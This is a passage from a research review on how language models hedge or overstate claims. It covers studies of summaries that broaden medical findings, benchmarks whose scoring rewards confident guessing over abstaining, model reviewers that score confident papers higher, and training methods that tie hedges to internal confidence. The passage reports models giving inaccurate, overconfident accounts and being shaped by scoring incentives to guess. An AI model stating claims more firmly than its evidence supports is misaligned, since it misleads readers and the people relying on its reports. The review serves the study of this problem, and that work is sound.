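| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
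| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made things worse in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. They ran the newest of these models in March 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Many of the broad claims still contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". In one abstract, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots than patients who took enoxaparin, another drug. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. Because the summary adds a hedge, a researcher who only counted hedges would consider it more cautious than the original, even though it turns a result about particular patients into a general claim.

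The conventions of summary writing don't seem to require such broad claims. Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

But this experiment doesn't test whether models respond to the strength of the evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source but didn't compare summaries of strong studies with summaries of weak ones. A model that broadened every finding by the same amount could get the same score as one that broadened only well-supported findings.

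### Sources of graded strength

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) used a more direct test, giving models evidence of varying reliability. More reliable evidence significantly raised the models' confidence, both as they stated it and as estimated by repeated sampling, but didn't always make their answers more accurate. Models can therefore respond to the quality of evidence in a prompt. This doesn't show that they also change how much they hedge unprompted. When Sadi and colleagues removed information from questions, hedging rose only modestly.

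Experts writing the IPCC's climate reports attach a confidence level to many statements. *ClimateX* (2023) is a collection of these statements for testing whether models can tell which level the experts chose, and *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a later test on the same collection. These tests measure how well models judge the experts' confidence, not how the models word their own claims. A model might also infer the level from the tone of the sentence. Statements based on the weakest evidence are mostly missing, because the final reports leave out nearly all statements with very low confidence.

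Medical reviews cover weak evidence better. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) uses questions balanced across levels of evidence certainty and examines how the models' performance varies with that level. Researchers could also count the hedges in the models' answers, but they would have to account for hedges in the articles the models read.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 openly downloadable models to grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale. The models did no better than chance, but many of the claims were nearly impossible to grade from the information provided. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trials, and their reference grades depended on an automatic score for how well each trial guarded against bias. The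 models saw only a short statement of the result, which often gives no hint of how the researchers ran the trial, so a reviewer with the same statement would also struggle to grade it. The test asked for a grade, so it doesn't show whether the models would have written "may" about the weaker claims.

If an experiment gives a model the conclusion of a review, the wording can reveal the grade given to the evidence. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of reviews, follows the GRADE rule of writing that a treatment "may reduce" a risk when certainty is low. Where a review gave no rating, the overview reports only whether the difference was statistically significant. A model that copied the overview's sentences on the rated results would seem to match its hedging to the evidence without having assessed it.

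### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary both the field and the strength of the evidence and then count the hedges in the answers. Belem, Wu and colleagues come closest, because they varied the genre and grouped the original sentences by how certain they sounded. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences. But those sentences differed in wording, and nobody measured the evidence behind them.

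A crossed design, in which every field appears with every level of evidence, would fill this gap. Researchers could invent findings in four fields, such as medicine, ecology, economics and psychology, so that the model couldn't rely on what it had learned about real results. Each finding would come with weak, moderate or strong evidence, described through facts such as the sample size and whether other teams got the same result. The prompt would ask for a one-paragraph report without mentioning uncertainty.

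Each description should also come in two versions, one plain and one with hedges, to show how much the model copies hedges from its source. Four fields, three levels of evidence and two kinds of wording make 24 conditions. An experimenter would need about 385 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hedging rates of 40% and 50% in any two conditions, at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 9,200 answers per model, fewer than half as many as Rathi and colleagues collected in each language.

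The results could then go into a single statistical model:

log-odds of a hedge = baseline + field + evidence + (field × evidence) + source wording

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that a claim contains a hedge to the chance that it doesn't. If models hedge only according to the habits of each field, the field term should be large and the evidence term close to zero. If they respond only to evidence, the reverse should hold. The combined term would show whether they respond to evidence more in some fields than in others, for example by hedging small studies in medicine but not in economics, and the last term measures copying.

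The levels of evidence must be comparable between fields, or the field term will partly measure real differences in evidence. A sample of 40 may be small for a drug trial but large for a study of a rare bird. Specialists could rate the evidence in each description without seeing the models' reports, and the researchers could then match descriptions across fields by those ratings. Philosophy would be hard to include, since few philosophical claims rest on samples.

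Even a model that hedges much more when evidence is weak could be imitating, because published reports of small studies often contain "may" and a model could learn to link the two. Some study descriptions should therefore contain a flaw that the model has to work out. For example, an ecologist might report, based on 4,000 recordings, that frogs call more on warm nights, after mentioning that the only thermometer had been stuck at 20°C all season. The large sample and firm wording would give a model little reason to hedge unless it had noticed that the temperature readings were useless.

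## How training and internal representations shape hedging

Language models first learn from large amounts of existing text, which teaches them where writers usually hedge. They later learn from answers that people or programs have graded, and the grading often gives little reward for expressing doubt. But models also form internal estimates of how reliable their answers are, and researchers have trained some models to match their wording to those estimates.

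### Hedges in the training text

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that people wrote. It learns that "may" is common in the discussion section of a paper and that "perhaps" is rare in a recipe. Each hedge depended on what its writer knew and how the writer wanted to sound, not on what the model knows. For example, a biographer who has seen a birth certificate gives the date without a hedge, and a model that copies the biographer's style will do the same even for people whose birthdays it never learned.

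Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why such a model will often get the date wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a poor imitation of its training text, which contains many birthdays. To estimate how many errors to expect, they compare writing statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. In this task, half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The language model can serve as the judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The two error rates then obey an inequality:

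share of errors in the model's writing ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that should be small after pretraining. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so V/E is about 1/364. If a model can't tell some people's true birthdays from the false ones, it misjudges about half the statements, so nearly all the birthdays it writes for those people will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

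This theory is about whether the date is right, not how firmly the model states it. If the true date is in May, "I think it was 3 July" is as wrong as "It was 3 July". But since most texts give birthdays without a hedge, a model that imitates them will probably state its wrong dates without one too. The work doesn't measure how often this happens. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, calls it "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

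### Grading that rewards guesses

Developers then train the model further and compare it with others on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should guess even when p is 5%. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would earn p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average, and the model should answer only when p is above 50%.

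*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Kalai and colleagues argue that models trained to do well on such tests are always in "test-taking" mode. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

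Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, which makes a similar case in *Why language models hallucinate*. It recommends that graders penalise confident errors more than uncertainty and give partial credit for expressing uncertainty appropriately.

The argument better explains why models seldom say "I don't know" than why they seldom say "probably". If a grader checks only the date, "probably 1883" earns the same point as "1883", so the scoring gives a model no reason to add the hedge or leave it out. Giving credit for "I don't know" wouldn't change this. To reward well-placed hedges, a grader would have to assign each one a probability and apply a rule such as the Brier score. If "probably" counted as 70%, a wrong answer with the hedge would get a penalty of 0.49, compared with 1 for a wrong answer stated as certain. A right answer would get a penalty of 0.09 with the hedge and none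 without it, so the score would also discourage hedging every answer.

### Evaluators that mark down hedges

Preference training can teach a language model to hedge less. People choose the better of two answers, or a program called a reward model predicts which they would choose, and the language model learns to produce answers that are likely to be chosen. If these judgments favor confident wording, the language model can improve its score by dropping hedges, whether or not it is sure.

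In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have this preference when they review scientific papers. They instructed Claude Opus 5 to write two versions of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, one more confident and one more cautious, while preserving the content. Six other models then reviewed both versions.

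All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one. The ratio ranged from 1.3:1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7:1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Based on Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, 21.0% of the papers would have been accepted only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious version. The preference appeared among both the papers the conference had accepted and those it had rejected.

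These rewrites changed hedges and boosters together. To test hedges separately, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a program to insert them into the confident versions. Hedges rose from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words, while boosters hardly changed. The table compares how three of the reviewers scored the papers with and without the added hedges.

| Reviewer | Lower score with hedges | Same score | Higher score with hedges |
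|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 70% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39% | 55% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40% | 34% | 26% |

Clumsy insertions may explain part of this penalty, because all three reviewers lowered their scores again when the researchers used the same method to add boosters to the cautious versions. But the cautious versions written by Claude Opus 5 should read more smoothly, and all six reviewers still scored them below the original papers. Those versions contained about nine times as many hedges as the originals (13.6 per 1,000 words compared with 1.5), so the experiment is stronger evidence of a penalty for heavy hedging than for an occasional "may".

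All six models gave the confident versions higher marks for evidence and soundness as well as for significance. A reviewer could reasonably prefer the confident version if it seems to claim a more important result, but that doesn't justify a higher mark for evidence, because the experiments were the same.

The models in this study reviewed papers and did not supply rewards for training. But if a developer used an evaluator with the same preference to supply those rewards, it would penalise informative hedges along with empty ones.

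### A direction for uncertain wording

Training changes the network's activations. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a single direction in these activations that governs how uncertain a model sounds.

They asked models short factual questions, using a prompt that encouraged expressions of uncertainty. A larger model scored how uncertain each answer sounded, and the researchers selected the questions with the highest and lowest scores. For each layer of the network, they averaged the activations at the last token of the questions in each group, then subtracted one average from the other:

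direction = average for uncertain-sounding answers − average for certain-sounding answers

To check that the direction affects wording, Ji and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering. Adding the direction made the answers sound more uncertain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets, so it wasn't specific to the first set's topics.

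They then compared how uncertain the wording sounded with the model's uncertainty over meaning. To measure the latter, they sampled several answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy of the groups. Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. The average correlation between the two measures was between 0.28 and 0.34 in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B.

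Refusals probably make some of these correlations look weaker than they are. A model that replies "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain, but its replies all mean the same thing, so their entropy is low. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of PopQA questions, and its correlation was only 0.05. On TriviaQA, where it refused 5%, the correlation was 0.59.

Ji and colleagues also used steering to reduce confident errors. When a model's answers varied more than its wording suggested, they pushed its activations towards uncertain wording, and pushed harder when the gap was larger. The table shows the share of questions that each model answered wrongly but confidently. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's averages, split the decrease in this share into wrong answers that disappeared and wrong answers that remained but no longer sounded confident.

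| Model | Before | After | Fewer wrong answers | Less confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 6.7 points | 3.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 29.1% | 11.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 34.6% | 5.0 points | 8.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% | 23.5% | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |

The wrong answers disappeared because the models refused more questions. The share of correct answers fell slightly in all four models. The direction therefore controls refusals as well as hedges. Before steering, few responses sounded uncertain without being refusals, so the direction may mainly reflect the difference between "I don't know" and an answer, rather than between "probably 1883" and "1883".

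Disturbing the activations in a random direction also reduced confident errors, though usually by less. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of confident errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with a random direction and to 26.2% with the direction Ji and colleagues found. On TriviaQA, the random direction produced about three quarters of the improvement that theirs did.

Neither reading explains these results on its own. If models chose their wording only by how much their answers varied, the correlations should be higher, even allowing for refusals. But a correlation of 0.60 would be surprising if the wording were only a matter of style, although some kinds of question may be both harder and usually answered more cautiously. Steering along the direction can make a model sound uncertain, but this doesn't show what normally moves the activations along it. A request for cautious academic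 prose might do so as easily as a hard question. Ji and colleagues used only short factual questions, so they could not compare these two causes.

### How models compute stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for a rating or has already done so by the time it finishes answering. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, where the researchers also work. They showed the model a question with its own answer, and it chose a rating such as "almost certain".

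The activations at the line break just after the answer affected the rating most. Steering them raised or lowered the rating, whereas steering the activations one token later had no effect. Because the model processes text from left to right, the later request for a rating can't have influenced the activations at the line break.

In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took the activations at this line break after an answer the model had rated low and put them in the same position after an answer it had rated high. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. They also blocked the model's attention to the question and answer while it produced the rating, which made little difference. With a short prompt, blocking attention to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a neighbouring position.

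The model therefore seems to assess its answer automatically, store the result and retrieve it when asked. The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, while token probabilities explained only 10%, so this assessment is more than a summary of those probabilities.

None of the answers contained a hedge, so these experiments don't show where unprompted hedges come from. But the timing suggests that a hedge's position limits what it can be based on. In "Krakatoa probably erupted in 1883", the hedge comes before the date, so it can't depend on an assessment that the model stores only after writing the date. Kumaran and colleagues found only a weak trace of the later rating just before the answer. A hedge at the end, as in "1883, I think", could use the stored assessment.

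A model's activations can also contain information about whether its answer is right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes models whose stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the signals for calibration and stated confidence are orthogonal in the activations. Steering along one should therefore leave the other unchanged, at least at that point in the network. This could explain how a model's wording can become more confident without its accuracy changing. The two signals may still rise and fall together, because a hard question can affect both.

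### Fine-tuning on matched hedges

Researchers can try to build the missing connection between a model's hedges and its confidence by training it on examples in which the two match. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* presents one such method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

For each of 5,654 PopQA questions, the researchers sampled ten answers from the model. They estimated the confidence of each answer from the other nine, then used a fixed list to convert this number into a phrase. For instance, a confidence between 55% and 70% became "likely", and one between 80% and 90% became "very likely". Another language model then added the phrase within the answer, or a template added it at the end. Finally, the researchers trained the original model on its own answers with the hedges added.

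The list is simpler than the lexicon in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, but it was enough to raise faithfulness, measured here by cMFG, well above what the models achieved when prompted to express uncertainty.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty | FUT, hedge worked in | FUT, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
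| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Since a model can score about 0.75 on this measure by writing "maybe" every time, these scores alone don't prove that the hedges were well placed. But OLMo 2 13B's phrases covered the whole scale, from "impossible" in 34% of its answers to "certain" in 2%. Accuracy fell slightly, by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three sets of questions, when the hedge was worked into the answer.

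The version with the hedge built in did better in all three models. In the examples given, the hedge usually comes before the answer, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director". Trained models can thus hedge fairly faithfully without relying on an assessment made after the answer.

OLMo 2 13B was about as faithful when the researchers trained it with a second list of phrases, or switched at random between the two lists. A confidence of 60% became "likely" with the first list and "reasonably possible" with the second. A model can therefore learn which words go with which level of confidence, much as medical reviewers learn when to write "may reduce".

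Both lists follow the order of ordinary English, however, so the result doesn't show that any set of words would work. Some of the phrases are also odd. "It is impossible that Grover pushed Big Bird" sounds like a denial, but under the first list it would mean that the model's answer is Grover, with very low confidence.

### Reinforcement learning for faithful confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) handled confidence and wording in separate steps. They first trained a model to put a numerical confidence score after each sentence, then had another model turn the scores into hedges.

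In the first stage, the model writes several responses to the same question. It earns more reward when its scores match its internal confidence, estimated by repeated sampling. Correct answers, scores that match its accuracy, and the right format also increase the reward. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The "metacognitive feedback" is an extra step. The model predicts what share of its scores match its internal confidence, and the researchers compare the prediction with the actual share:

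Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Suppose half of the scores in a response match. Z is 0.84 if the model predicted 90% and 1 if it predicted 50%. When a response is more faithful than average, the training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z. The model therefore learns most from faithful responses whose faithfulness it judged correctly.

The table gives average faithfulness over ten sets of questions, measured with a revised version of cMFG that is less sensitive to how a model's confidence is distributed.

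| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the extra step | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the extra step, scores as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With the extra step, scores turned into hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 with MetaFaith prompts. The extra step made a large difference for Qwen3 8B, which became slightly less faithful when trained without it.

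The second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, adds the hedges, so the trained model doesn't learn when to write "probably". Gemini receives a choice of phrases for each score, along with details such as the style and intended audience. Confidence determines how strong the hedge should be, while register can influence which of the suitable phrases appears. Human judges found the resulting hedges more natural than FUT's in 98% of comparisons.

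### Less specific answers instead of hedges

A model can also express uncertainty by making a less precise claim. If it isn't sure that a bridge opened in 1932, it can write "in the early 1930s" instead of "probably in 1932". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a method that rewrites claims in this way. The method treats an imprecise claim as a set of possible answers, so "in the early 1930s" stands for several years. A larger set makes the claim more likely to be true but less useful.

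Conformal methods are statistical methods that produce a set of possible answers and guarantee how often the set contains the right one. Someone could ask, for example, for claims that are true 90% of the time, and the method would make the claims as vague as necessary to reach that rate. Jiang and colleagues also used the approach to train models to rewrite their own claims.

A broader answer, such as saying that a bridge opened "in the early 1930s", avoids the problem of deciding what "probably" means, since anyone can check whether it is true. But a count of hedges can miss a model's uncertainty altogether, and readers may not notice it either, because people also write "in the early 1930s" when the exact year doesn't matter. The method suits dates and quantities better than questions such as whether a drug works, which may have no useful broader answer.

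### Whether the trained link survives in new domains

Without special training, the level of confidence at which a model says "probably" varies between sets of questions. Training seems to make the link between hedges and confidence more consistent. OLMo 2 13B, which learned its hedges from PopQA, scored 0.78 on that set and 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. The models trained with metacognitive feedback also learned only from PopQA, but their numerical scores had a faithfulness of at least 0.81 on all ten sets, which included mathematics. Training on mathematical word problems instead gave averages of 0.80 and 0.81.

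Liu, Caciularu and colleagues write that FUT works mainly on questions similar to those it was trained on, but their figures don't clearly show this. For Llama 3.1 8B, FUT raised faithfulness by 0.09 on PopQA and by 0.15 on mathematics problems, and lowered it by 0.02 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. For Qwen3 8B, the gain was larger on MMLU than on PopQA. FUT's gains seem uneven and often small, but not limited to one kind of question.

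A new subject is also an easier test for a trained model than a new kind of text. All these results come from questions with known answers. Neither team tested whether a trained model keeps the same link between hedges and confidence when it writes a journal abstract, a news story and a patient leaflet about the same finding. Models often change how certain a finding sounds when they rewrite it as news, so a link learned from short answers might not hold in other genres.

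Even a stable link would not make hedges reflect the strength of the evidence. FUT bases its hedges on how consistently the model answers, and Liu, Caciularu and colleagues use the same kind of estimate. If a model always repeats the result of one small trial, FUT would teach it to write "It is certain".
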